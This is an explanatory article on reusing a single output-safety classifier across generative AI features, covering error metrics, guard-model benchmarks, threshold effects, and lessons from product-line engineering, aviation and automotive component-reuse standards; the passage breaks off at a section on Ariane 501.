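# Can one output-safety classifier be reused across many generative features?

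## What an output-safety classifier does and what it means to reuse one

An output-safety classifier is a machine-learning model that reads a generative AI system's output and labels it safe or unsafe, so that software can stop a harmful output before it reaches a person or takes effect. Many developers call it a guard model or a guardrail. The output comes from another model, the generator, and reaches people through a feature, such as a chat assistant or a document search tool. Each feature is a product or function with its own users, inputs and purpose, and a written policy defines which outputs count as harmful in it. Companies often build one classifier and attach it to many features, which raises the question of how much of what they learned about it in one feature holds in the next.

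Most current classifiers follow a pattern that Meta set with Llama Guard in 2023. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes this pattern as a language model that takes in a prompt, a list of hazard categories and optionally a response, and returns a verdict. A developer can change the list without retraining the model. Google's ShieldGemma, IBM's Granite Guardian and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard share the design. These models mostly have between one and nine billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). At that size they need a graphics processor to answer quickly, because a verdict can take seconds on an ordinary processor.

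### From output to verdict

Suppose someone asks a chat assistant how to clear a blocked drain, and the reply recommends mixing two cleaning products that give off a poisonous gas together. A check on the prompt alone would miss the danger because the request is innocent. Conversely, a harmful request may end in a refusal. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 5,000 exchanges with four generators and found that 57% of the prompts were unsafe but only 45% of the final responses were, even though two of the generators had been edited not to refuse.

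The feature passes the reply to the classifier, alone or with the prompt. The prompt often matters, because a reply like "yes, twice a day" means little without the question. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) documents a classifier that accepts a prompt and, optionally, an image, a response and a policy. It returns separate labels for the prompt and the response.

A classifier's label usually comes from a score between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the output is to be harmful. The classifier flags every output that scores at or above a set threshold. In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, Husain and Saha (2026) noticed people relying on a default threshold of 0.50 without checking whether it suited their task. In their example, a model scores every bad item 0.40 and every good one 0.10, so a threshold of 0.30 separates the two perfectly, while 0.50 misses every bad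 item. They write about detecting errors in an AI agent's work, but thresholds work the same way for safety. Some classifiers give graded labels instead of a number. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard uses "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe", and a developer who decides whether to treat "controversial" as safe or unsafe is in effect setting a threshold.

Depending on the verdict, the feature may then withhold the reply, show it with a warning, or send it to a person for review. If the feature blocks harmful replies, the user has to wait for the verdict. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the ride-hailing company Uber that must check each reply before the customer receives it. A feature that normally displays text as it is generated may have to hold that text back.

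### Counting the errors

To test the classifier, people label a sample of outputs by hand and compare their labels with the classifier's. The counts below are invented for illustration and describe 1,000 replies from a chat assistant.

| | Classifier flags | Classifier passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Suppose a classifier checks 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful, and flags 80 of the harmful outputs and 45 of the harmless ones. Its recall, the share of harmful outputs it flags, is 80%. The 20 harmful outputs it doesn't flag are misses. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless outputs it flags, is 5% (45 of 900). Some evaluators report the complement, 95%, as specificity. Its precision, the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, is 64% (80 of 125). Precision depends on the base rate, the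 share of all outputs that are harmful, which is 10% here. If harm were rarer, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a lower precision.

F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / 1.44 ≈ 0.71

High recall is easy to achieve, because a classifier that flags everything has a recall of 100%. The small model Qwen2.5-Omni-3B came close to this in *Omni-UBench* (2026), a benchmark of guardrails for text, images and other media. It scored 80.3 on safety but only 34.5 on utility, because it labelled a large share of harmless queries harmful.

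Calibration concerns the confidence that the classifier attaches to its verdicts. If it is well calibrated, about 90% of the verdicts that carry 90% confidence are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. The evaluator sorts the verdicts into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

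ECE = Σ (group size / total) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose the classifier in the table gives every flag 90% confidence and every pass 98%. Its flags are right 64% of the time, a gap of 26 points, and its passes are right 97.7% of the time, a gap of 0.3 points. The ECE is then 0.125 × 26 + 0.875 × 0.3, or about 3.5 points. This looks small even though the classifier is badly overconfident about the outputs it flags, which are the ones the feature acts on.

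### What current classifiers achieve

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, compared guardrail models in 2026 in partnership with NVIDIA, which had several of its own models in the comparison. Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently. Its report, *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, covers 7,232 items from three public datasets: 1,699 from WildGuardTest; 5,083 from ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, about 7% of them toxic; and 450 from XSTest, a hand-built set with many harmless questions that sound dangerous. The main score is the average of the three F1 scores, weighted equally. The company measured delay separately, on 450 of the prompts.

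Artificial Analysis advises buyers that the right balance depends on the product. Consumer chat and creative tools can tolerate a few misses and should avoid blocking harmless content, whereas clinical tools and child safety need high recall, even if that means more false alarms. But the benchmark has a large gap for anyone choosing an output classifier, because Artificial Analysis tested only user prompts, left the response slot empty, and scored no model outputs.

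In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared their own classifier with others on responses from five public test sets. They worked at two Chinese universities and named no outside sponsor. The table shows some of their results. "Strict" counts Qwen3Guard's controversial label as unsafe, and "loose" counts it as safe.

| Classifier | Recall on responses (%) | F1 on responses (%) | Delay per input (ms) |
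|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 52.5 | 64.4 | 62 |
| WildGuard | 72.3 | 77.9 | 74 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 74.2 | 79.1 | 64 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 83.0 | 81.3 | 64 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 79.9 | 81.0 | 792 |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 86.3 | 81.4 | 244 |
| REALGUARD 8B | 83.0 | 81.6 | 57 |

Even the highest recall here leaves about one harmful response in seven undetected. Wu and colleagues, from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology and the oil company Aramco, provide more direct evidence on false blocks. They tested 18 guard models, and the one with the best F1 on final responses, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, missed 10.6% of the harmful responses and flagged 14.8% of the harmless ones. Few companies could accept that rate of false blocks in a consumer product. The rate is probably lower in everyday chat, because the harmless responses in this test include many refusals of harmful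 requests, and a refusal can share much of its vocabulary with the request.

GuardReasoner is slow because it writes out its reasoning before each verdict. It is doubtful that this improves accuracy. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, compared classifiers built on the same base model with and without written reasoning and found no gain. Liu and colleagues argue for a compressed form of reasoning, but their control experiments fit Na's result fairly well. Compared with training on labels alone, further training with written reasoning gave a mean F1 that was 0.5 points higher in the smallest model, 0.2 lower in the middle one, and 0.7 higher in the largest.

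A faster alternative to a separate classifier is a probe, a small classifier that uses the internal activity of a model already running. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), classifiers of seven to nine billion parameters took 50 to 90 milliseconds per input, while a probe added about 4. But a probe is trained on the internal activity of one particular generator, so a company with several generators could not simply reuse the same probe for all of them.

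Public money pays for some of this testing. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre built GuardBench, a collection of 40 datasets. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports scores of 85% and 86% on it for IBM's four best models. The benchmark is independent of IBM, but IBM reported the results itself.

### Weights, threshold and evidence

Sharing one classifier across features saves annotation and maintenance work. Liu and colleagues trained their largest model in only about 120 hours of processor time, but they needed 127,544 annotated examples, and few features come with anything like that many. Writing a separate safety specification for each feature also creates upkeep, because Pal and colleagues point out that a specification must change whenever the agent's prompts, tools or data sources do. A shared classifier also makes decisions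 more consistent, since guard models from different developers use different lists of hazards and would disagree about what to block. Engineers can repair a fault once for every feature, although a fault they haven't found also affects every feature.

Take a company that has validated a classifier on a general chat assistant. Its staff labelled a sample of replies, chose a threshold, and recorded the recall and the false-positive rate. The company now wants the classifier in three more features:

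- A question-answering tool retrieves documents and writes answers from them, so its outputs may contain long passages that the generator did not compose.
- A story writer for children produces fiction, in which a dragon's threat is harmless but a cheerful account of playing with matches may not be.
- An agent sends email and edits files, so the output that needs checking may be a command to another program and contain no offensive word.

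Whether each of these features needs fresh tests depends on how it differs from the chat assistant. "Reusing the classifier" can mean reusing its trained weights, its threshold, or the evidence that it works, and the company can keep one of these while replacing another.

The classifier accepts text and the story writer produces text, so the company can reuse the weights and get verdicts on the first day, but this doesn't show whether the verdicts are accurate.

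The threshold is a single number or setting that is easy to copy or change, but changing it can greatly affect a classifier's results. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), who work at the AI company Domyn, tested the four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard and 13 other models on 79,331 prompts. With no change to Qwen3Guard's weights, counting "controversial" as unsafe raised its recall from 47% to 84%, which moved it from tenth place to first on that measure, and cut its precision from 89% to 69%.

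The best setting also depends on the text being classified. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the strict setting of the eight-billion-parameter version had a higher F1 than the other setting on responses (81.3 against 79.1) but a much lower one on user requests (76.5 against 83.7). The better setting can differ even between sets of responses. Strict scored seven points higher on SafeRLHF but about one and a half points lower on XSTest. A threshold that a company tuned on its chat assistant may therefore not be the best one for its other features.

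The dispute is mostly about the evidence. A recall of 80% describes how a classifier performs on a particular set of outputs, but the company would like to treat it as a property of the classifier alone. Sometimes this does little harm. The eight-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 scored an F1 of 65.1 on responses in tests by Liu and colleagues and 66.0 in tests by Wu and colleagues, which used entirely different data. WildGuard's score, however, was 77.9 in the first study and 69.9 in the second.

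Changing only the harmless examples in a test can substantially change a classifier's results. The study of residual streams set thresholds that allowed a 1% false-positive rate. At those thresholds, ShieldGemma's recall was 80% to 95% when the harmless prompts were everyday instructions, but 15% to 31% when they came from XSTest. WildGuard's recall stayed at 97.5% or above in every combination, so such a drop is not inevitable, but the easier test alone would not have revealed how far ShieldGemma's recall could fall. NVIDIA's classifier also gave different results on three sets of inputs that NVIDIA assumed to be harmless. It flagged 0.1% of one set, 3% of another and 6% of the third, which consisted of questions about document images.

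Pal and colleagues at Uber tested the alternative, a guardrail written for one feature. They compared a generic guardrail built on a language model with one that had its own lists of what a given agent may and may not do. With the agent-specific guardrail, accuracy rose from 85.7% to 95.9%, and the rate of wrongly approved items fell from 25.0% to 4.7%. However, Uber designed both the agent-specific guardrail and the benchmark, and much of the gain came from detecting requests outside the agent's job, where the detection rate rose from 57.3% to 93.5%. Such requests can be harmless, as when someone asks a ride-booking agent for a recipe. Part of the difference therefore comes from what each guardrail had to look for, and a shared output-safety classifier might not lag as far behind in detecting harm itself.

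Developers of classifiers do not promise that their test results will apply to a new use. NVIDIA writes that integrating such a model "requires additional testing using use-case-specific data", of both the component and the whole system. Liu and colleagues ask for regular evaluation on data from the domain of use. Neither gives a rule for deciding which differences between two features make the old results unusable.

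## How product-line engineering shares one component among many products

Makers of cars and medical devices have long built families of similar products from common parts, and they too must decide which tests to repeat for each product. Software engineers call such a family a software product line. Under the standard definition, quoted in *A Dynamic Tracing Model for Agile Software Product Lines Domain Engineering* (2018), developers must build the products "from a common set of core assets in a prescribed way". Core assets can include software, architectures, budgets and test plans. "In a prescribed way" means that the organisation plans the reuse in advance, rather than copying code from an old project because it happens to fit.

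The products in a line differ at variation points. For example, a car maker may sell the same lane-keeping software with a sound warning, a visual warning or both. *Product line Development Architectural Model* (2013) explains that developers have to foresee these points and build a mechanism for each choice. They can then derive a new product by choosing an option at each point.

Product-line engineering consists of domain engineering, in which a team builds the core assets, and application engineering, in which other teams configure and assemble products from them. *Early-Stage Product Line Validation Using LLMs* (2026) divides domain engineering into four phases. The team sets the boundaries of the product line, collects the common and varying requirements, designs and builds the core assets, and tests them before anyone reuses them.

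### The classifier as a core asset

For a company with one output-safety classifier, the trained weights are the core asset, and the team that trains them does the domain engineering. The chat assistant, the document search tool and the other generative features are the products. Product-line engineers use "feature" to mean an optional characteristic of a product, such as the display on a medical pump, but "option" is less confusing here.

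A classifier has at least four variation points to set for each feature: the policy, the threshold, the context it receives along with the output, and the action to take when it flags something. The invented settings below show how much four features of one company could differ while using the same weights.

| Variation point | Chat assistant | Document search tool | Children's story writer | Email agent |
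|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | General list of hazards | General list, with an exception for quoted sources | Allows a dragon's threats, forbids dangers a child could imitate | Covers harmful commands as well as harmful text |
| Threshold | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Context supplied | User's prompt | Prompt and retrieved passages | Prompt and the story so far | The task and the proposed command |
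| Action on a flag | Withhold the reply | Show a warning | Withhold the story | Ask the user to confirm |

These choices affect one another. If the document tool starts to supply retrieved passages, the scores will shift, and the same threshold will give a different false-positive rate. A team can later change the threshold, and in many classifiers the policy, without retraining. Changing the context is harder. If the domain team trained the classifier only on prompts and replies, a feature that needs to supply retrieved passages may have to wait until the classifier is retrained.

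### A shared platform at DoorDash

The delivery company DoorDash began with a single moderation system and turned it into something close to a product line. The system screens messages between people rather than the output of a generative model, so it is more useful as an example of how to organise sharing than as evidence about output classifiers. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025) describes the original version, which checks messages between customers and couriers. A small classifier, which DoorDash trained on about 10 million data points from an earlier set-up, clears most messages. A large language model then scores the rest for profanity, threats and sexual content.

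In a 2026 talk also titled *SafeChat*, Pereira recounts that other teams soon wanted the same for profile pictures, names at sign-up, food reviews and fraud. DoorDash scrapped the system but kept the trained classifier, and built a platform on which any team can assemble its own pipeline from shared models. Each team decides when an item passes from one model to the next and what action to take. In the chat pipeline, for example, a message goes to the large model if the small classifier gives it an unsafe score above 0.5. The safety team censors swear words, blocks insults, and answers threats by blocking the message and offering the other person a free cancellation.

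DoorDash does not share one model across all types of content, and it tested images and voice separately. For images, it sent every picture to an outside vision service for two weeks without acting on the results. Staff reviewed the flagged pictures and a sample of the others, and found too many false positives to use the service. The company then picked a model with finer categories and adjusted its thresholds over several rounds of review. For voice, it ran a model on all calls but took no automatic action until reviewers were satisfied with the model's accuracy.

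Pereira reports that incidents of verbal abuse fell by roughly half after the chat system launched. This before-and-after figure covers only one feature, so we can't use it to judge whether the other teams did better with shared models than they would have with their own.

### Dividing the tests

A domain team can establish some facts about a classifier that hold in every feature, such as the format of its verdicts and the time it needs for a text of a given length. The team can also measure recall on a general test set, a good way to reject a bad version early. But it cannot know what each feature's outputs will look like or which policy and threshold the feature team will choose, so application testing has to cover these.

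The domain team can still do much of the preparation. Since test plans count as core assets, the domain team can write one set of instructions for sampling, labelling and scoring, for each feature team to apply to its own outputs. On DoorDash's platform, for example, a team runs its pipeline on historical data, a person marks the results as correct or incorrect, and the platform calculates error rates. Pereira considers about a thousand examples a good number to label, because people who had to label more began to answer carelessly. Pereira adds in *After It Works* that DoorDash ties its measurements to the number of incidents rather than to model accuracy, since moderation often has no clear right answer.

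Mistakes can also lie in the shared description of the options, where tests of a single product may not reveal them. *Potential Errors and Test Assessment in Software Product Line Engineering* (2015) proposes planting deliberate faults in that description and in the shared design, then checking whether the tests detect them. A company could try this with its classifier by giving the document tool the email agent's threshold. If the document tool still passes all its tests, they would also miss the same mix-up if it happened by accident.

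### Why nobody can test every combination

With only a few options, a product line has too many possible products to test them all. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of ten on/off settings, which have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. At a thousand labelled outputs per combination, a company would need more than a million labels.

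Testers need far fewer tests because most software failures depend on one setting or on two together. Kuhn and colleagues give an example of the second kind, a program that fails only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300. To find such failures, testers use pairwise testing, choosing a set of tests in which every pair of options appears in all four states: both on, both off, and each on without the other.

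For ten options, six tests are enough. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) gives the method. The tester switches every option off in the first test, then switches each option on in exactly three of the other five tests, using a different set of three for each option. There are ten ways to choose three tests out of five, so the method can handle up to ten options. Here is the result for ten invented classifier options.

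| Option | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Test 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier receives the prompt | off | on | on | on | off | off |
| Classifier receives retrieved passages | off | on | on | off | on | off |
| Strict threshold | off | on | on | off | off | on |
| Fiction policy | off | on | off | on | on | off |
| Long outputs split into pieces | off | on | off | on | off | on |
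| Outputs in several languages | off | on | off | off | on | on |
| Outputs include commands | off | off | on | on | on | off |
| Second generator | off | off | on | on | off | on |
| Checks while text is still appearing | off | off | on | off | on | on |
| Flag leads to a block, not a warning | off | off | off | on | on | on |

Any two options are both off in test 1. They are both on in at least one other test, because two groups of three chosen from the other five tests must overlap. Because the groups differ, each option is also on in some test where the other is off. Five tests in total would not be enough, since by the survey's formula they can cover at most four options.

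Pairwise tests can miss failures that occur only when three or more settings combine. Three on/off options have eight combinations, so six tests miss at least two of the eight for every trio of options. In the table, no test combines a strict threshold, the fiction policy and a missing prompt. With those settings, a classifier would have to classify a dragon's threat without the request for a dragon story, and it might well produce more false alarms than with any other settings. Testing all eight combinations for every trio of ten options takes twelve tests.

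Kuhn and colleagues warn that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of a system's bugs, or more. In one NASA application, 67% of the failures depended on only one setting, 93% on at most two, and 98% on at most three. No failure in the systems they discuss depended on more than six settings.

These percentages come from conventional software, such as a browser, a server and medical devices, and they may not hold for a learned classifier. A conventional program passes or fails each test, but a classifier's recall declines by degrees, so the tester has to decide how large a drop counts as a failure. Kuhn and colleagues also stress that a test is of little use unless the tester knows the correct answer, which for a classifier has to come from people. Some options therefore take much less work to test than others. A team can try several thresholds on the same labelled outputs, but a new policy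 needs new labels, and a second generator needs both new outputs and new labels.

A more serious limit is that features differ mainly in the text they produce, and an on/off setting describes text poorly. With six well-chosen tests, the company may discover that two settings clash, but it still needs a sample of real stories to find out how the classifier handles them.

### One safety argument for many products

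In safety-critical industries, developers also have to explain why their tests are sufficient. They do this in an assurance case, a structured argument with a main claim at the top, narrower claims that support it, and evidence such as test results or proofs at the bottom. For the story writer, the main claim might be that children rarely see a harmful story. Three narrower claims could support it:

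- The policy covers the harms that matter to children.
- The classifier's recall on stories is high enough at the chosen threshold.
- The software withholds every story that the classifier flags.

A manufacturer with dozens or thousands of product variants cannot write a new argument for each. In *PLACIDUS*, Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2024) propose writing the argument once and marking each part with the options it applies to. An engineer then gets the argument for one product by removing the parts whose marks do not match. For instance, the argument for the story writer would omit a claim about retrieved passages. The same wording can also mean different things for different products. "The classifier catches most harmful outputs" would, because each feature's policy defines "harmful" differently.

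The tools that supply the evidence have to handle the whole product line too. Murphy and colleagues require such a tool to give the same answer as an ordinary tool would give for each product alone. If f is the ordinary analysis, F its product-line version, L the product line and c one choice of options, then:

F(L), restricted to c = f(L restricted to c)

They tried the method on a product line of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients. The line had six options and 36 valid combinations. The main claim was that after an alarm the pump gives no dose until someone clears the alarm. A search of the pump's design found every kind of alarm and the options under which it occurs, and they added one branch to the argument for each kind. For the branch about unsafe dose rates, they used a model checker, a program that explores all the states of a design to see whether a property always holds.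 One run covered every pump that monitors its dose rate. They also needed evidence that the model checker is reliable, but they could produce this once and reuse it in other branches.

The structure of such an argument would suit a shared classifier, but the evidence is harder to share. The model checker could prove a statement about many pumps at once because it had an exact description of how they behave. Nobody has such a description of how a classifier will behave on children's stories, so engineers need to measure its recall separately in each feature. But a single check could confirm that the software withholds flagged outputs in all the features that use the same blocking code.

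### Tracing a change to the products it affects

A marked argument is especially useful after a change. In *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases*, Shahin, Kokaly and Chechik (2021) link the parts of a system to the claims that depend on them. When engineers change a part, an algorithm finds the other parts the change could affect, follows the links to the claims, and continues from each claim to whatever depends on it. It labels a claim "revise" if its content may be out of date, "recheck" if it may no longer hold, and "reuse" otherwise.

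Shahin and colleagues use the example of a lane-management system for cars with optional sound and visual warnings. A change to the visual warning affects two claims and three pieces of evidence. One of those claims and two pieces of the evidence apply to every car in the product line, but only cars with the visual warning need the recheck. They also wrote a machine-checked proof that their algorithm gives the same result as analyzing each car separately, because a bug that overlooked an affected claim could lead to an accident.

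A product line may also gain new products. Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, extended the method to this case and tested it on a line of infusion pumps with 20 valid combinations. They changed the visual display so that it also showed past infusions, and added an option to program the pump, which raised the number of combinations to 25. The analysis sorted the pumps as follows:

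- Existing pumps without a display kept all their evidence.
- Existing pumps with a display needed a recheck, but only of the evidence from the model checker.
- Programmable pumps started with no assurance at all, partly because the new option introduced an alarm that no branch of the argument covered.

A manufacturer could therefore release the update immediately for the pumps in the first group and hold it back for the others. Each claim gets the worst label among the parts that support it, so one missing piece of evidence can affect the main claim.

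These rules are strict when applied to a classifier. If analysis cannot establish whether old evidence still holds, the procedure marks it "recheck" for every product the change affects. Inspecting a classifier's new weights doesn't reveal whether its recall on stories has held up, so new weights require a recheck in every feature. A new threshold in the story writer requires a recheck only in the story writer. A new feature starts with no evidence that the classifier is accurate there, however good its results in other features. A company that has kept each feature's labelled outputs can recheck without much effort by running the new weights on all of them.

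The method finds only the effects that someone has linked to a part of the system. If teenagers start using a story writer meant for small children, the software has not changed, so the algorithm would have nothing to trace. Industrial experience with the method is also lacking. In each of their two studies, Murphy and colleagues built only a partial argument, which they designed themselves to demonstrate the method. They ask for trials with working safety engineers.

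### What features gain and lose by sharing

The best reason to share a classifier is that harmful outputs are rare. If one output in 500 is harmful, staff have to label about 50,000 random outputs to find 100 harmful ones. If four features pool their examples, staff could label 12,500 outputs from each. This works only if harm looks similar in all four features and their policies define it the same way. For example, a hundred abusive chat replies would do little to help a classifier recognise a dangerous file command.

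Repairs to a shared classifier also reach every feature that uses it. At DoorDash, the small classifier cleared some unsafe messages because they used abbreviations, so those messages never reached the large model. Pereira learned of such gaps when people reported incidents, then had to collect enough abusive messages with abbreviations to retrain the classifier. Shared repairs help most where complaints are unlikely, such as in an agent that edits files while nobody is watching.

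Automatic retraining may not expose such blind spots. According to Pereira, DoorDash trains the small classifier on the large model's judgments. If the large model judges only messages the small classifier flagged, those judgments will include none of the small classifier's misses. To find those misses, engineers would also have to send the large model a sample of cleared messages.

Algorithmic monoculture is the reliance of many decision-makers on one algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled employers who hire from the same pool of applicants. They showed that a shared algorithm can make hiring worse overall, even if it is more accurate than the judgment each employer would use alone. A shared ranking removes the chance that a second employer, judging independently, will spot a good applicant whom the first underrated. Their result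 does not apply directly to safety classifiers, because features do not compete for a limited supply of outputs.

When the same text passes through two features, sharing one classifier loses most of the benefit of a second check. Suppose the chat assistant writes a fraudulent message and the email agent sends it. If each feature has its own classifier, and each misses 20% of such messages independently, both will miss 4%. If they use the same classifier with the same settings, the second check adds almost nothing and about 20% get through. Separate classifiers would probably miss between 4% and 20%, since developers tend to train them on similar public data.

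In *Picking on the Same Person?*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measured how often the same people got a bad result from every system, compared with how often this would happen if the systems' errors were independent. Sharing training data reliably made it more common. Sharing a large pretrained model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers adapted it to each task. Similarly, if a shared safety classifier mistook a harmless way of writing, such as a dialect, for abuse, a person who wanted help with text written that way would run into blocks in every feature that used the classifier.

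A bad update reaches every feature that shares the classifier, just as a good one does, and an average can hide the problem. Suppose chat replies make up 90% of the harmful outputs in a company's test set and stories make up the other 10%. New weights raise recall on chat replies from 80% to 84% but lower it on stories from 80% to 60%. Overall recall rises from 80% to 81.6%, so the update looks like an improvement. The company would see the drop on stories only if it measured recall separately for each feature.

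Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, argue against relying on a single learned safety mechanism. A filter that prevents collisions cannot detect when handing someone a knife is dangerous, and a language model that could detect this is too slow to prevent a collision. They want separate modules that engineers can verify and update independently. Their position paper is about robots and divides the work by type of failure rather than by product, so its argument supports sharing a set of specialised classifiers across all features at least as well as it supports building one classifier per feature. Kim and colleagues also point out that catastrophic failures seldom appear in training data. Splitting that data between features would leave each classifier with even fewer examples.

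### Shared weights with local adjustments

Many companies can compromise between using one identical classifier everywhere and having a separate one for each feature. The simplest way is to share the weights and let each feature's team set its own threshold, much as DoorDash's teams set their own conditions. Setting a threshold takes few labelled examples and doesn't affect other features. But a threshold cannot change how the classifier ranks outputs. If a dragon's threat scores 0.8 and a cheerful account of playing with matches scores 0.3, any threshold that blocks the account of matches will also block the dragon's threat, even if the feature should allow it.

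A small extra layer can change the order in which the classifier ranks outputs. Engineers keep the shared weights fixed and train the layer on labelled outputs from one feature to turn the classifier's internal signals into a new score. The layer could learn that, in stories, threats matter less and dangerous acts that readers could copy matter more. It needs more labelled examples than a threshold does, and it can use only the information that the shared weights preserve. If those weights don't capture an abbreviation's meaning, a layer on top of them probably cannot recover it, so the features would still share that blind spot.

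Local adjustments also make some changes easier to trace. A new layer for the story writer requires rechecking only that feature, but new shared weights may disrupt every layer and threshold that teams have fitted to the old ones. A company can limit this risk by running the new version alongside the old one without acting on the new version's classifications, and by letting each feature switch only after its own tests pass. The company must then run several versions for a time, and the last features to switch wait longest for the fix.

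## What aviation and car safety rules let a reused component carry over

Aircraft makers buy software components, such as operating systems and communication protocols, that suppliers hope to sell for many aircraft. Suppliers once had no procedure for transferring accepted test data from one company's project to another's. For each system, they either repeated the work or traced their data to an earlier approval and argued that the data were still valid. *Reusable Software Components* (AC 20-148, 2004), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes a procedure for reusing this data. Suppliers don't have to follow it, but it is unusually precise about which evidence counts again in a new product.

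### Full, partial or no credit

The circular divides the work between a developer, who writes the component, and an integrator, who builds it into an aircraft system. With a shared classifier, the team that trains it would be the developer and each feature's team an integrator, much like the division of testing in a product line. In aviation, the two sides together have to meet the objectives of DO-178B, a standard for airborne software. The procedure runs as follows:

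1. The developer writes a plan that goes through the objectives one by one. For each, the plan gives the credit the developer is seeking, the assumptions behind it, the evidence, and the work left for the integrator.
2. The developer, the integrator and the FAA agree on the plan for a first aircraft project.
3. The developer builds and tests the component, then hands over the test results, a list of known problems and a data sheet.
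4. The integrator confirms that the assumptions hold, finishes the remaining work, and tests the component in the new system.
5. The FAA certifies the product and only then writes an acceptance letter for the component.
6. In a later project, the FAA looks at the letter, the assumptions and any problems that have come up in service.

Credit means that the FAA counts an objective as met. A developer can claim full credit only if the integrator has nothing left to do. Otherwise the credit is partial, even if the developer has described every remaining step. Credit also depends on the developer's assumptions. For example, the developer may have assumed that the integrator will use the same compiler (the program that turns source code into machine code) with the same options. An integrator who changes the compiler loses credit for the objectives that rest on this assumption.

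The integrator usually has to do a large share of the work. The FAA warns that a reusable component is unlikely to satisfy every objective, and lists timing, memory use, robustness and integration tests among the things a developer typically cannot settle alone. The developer also has to analyze what each adjustable setting does and list the tests it affects, so that the integrator knows which tests to repeat after changing it. A classifier's threshold is a setting of this kind.

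### What acceptance covers

Once the FAA has accepted a component by letter, a later project may use it without a new FAA review of the component's own data. The component must be unchanged and stay within the limits in the letter, and the new use must raise no concerns about safety, installation, operation, function or performance. The new project still has to show that its whole system complies, and the FAA states in each letter that acceptance in one project "is not approval in any other project".

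A changed component loses its acceptance. The developer must work out what the change affects, repeat the relevant tests, and get the new version accepted as part of a project. The developer also keeps a list of everyone who uses the component, and integrators report faults found in service to the developer and the FAA. If the FAA orders a safety correction to one system that contains the component, the component may lose its reusable status everywhere.

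In early 2026 the FAA still listed the 2004 circular as active, but it refers throughout to DO-178B, from 1992. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises the newer DO-178C. If an applicant works to something other than DO-178B, under the circular the FAA decides whether the reuse procedure applies.

### The safety element out of context

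Car suppliers often have to start work before anyone has designed the car. ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of electronics in cars, allows this through the "safety element out of context", a component that a supplier develops without knowing the final system. Typical examples are microcontrollers and general-purpose communication software. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2012) covers the idea in a part that gives guidance rather than requirements.

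Since the supplier has no car to derive requirements from, it must assume them. ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry's association, distinguishes assumed safety requirements, which describe what the component must do, from assumptions of use, which describe what the rest of the car must do for it. A supplier of speed-measuring software might assume that the software must never report zero while the car is moving, and that the sensor will deliver a new reading every ten milliseconds. The supplier records both kinds of assumption in a safety manual.

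The integrator then derives safety requirements from the actual car, compares them with the assumed ones, and checks every assumption of use. If something doesn't match, the component is unsuitable or the car needs an additional safety measure. For example, if the sensor delivers a reading only every fifty milliseconds, the supplier's tests no longer support the claim, however good they were. ZVEI cautions that integrators easily overlook the effort this takes.

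A company that moves its own classifier from a chat assistant to a story writer is in roughly the position of the aviation developer, since the classifier has already worked in one real product. A company that downloads a classifier from NVIDIA or Google is closer to the car maker, because the classifier's developer had to guess what feature it would be used in, and the company has to check whether those guesses fit its own feature.

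Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, propose writing a reusable component's assumptions as contracts. Each contract pairs an assumption about the surroundings with a guarantee about the component. Strong contracts must hold wherever anyone uses the component, while weak ones describe behaviour that holds only in some settings. They demonstrated the method on software, reused in two construction machines, that moves a lifting arm to a preset position. If a guarantee comes from a test, its assumption has to record the test conditions. A strong contract for a classifier could require complete text under a certain length. A weak one could guarantee 80% recall, but only on English chat replies under the general policy at a threshold of 0.5.

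### Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

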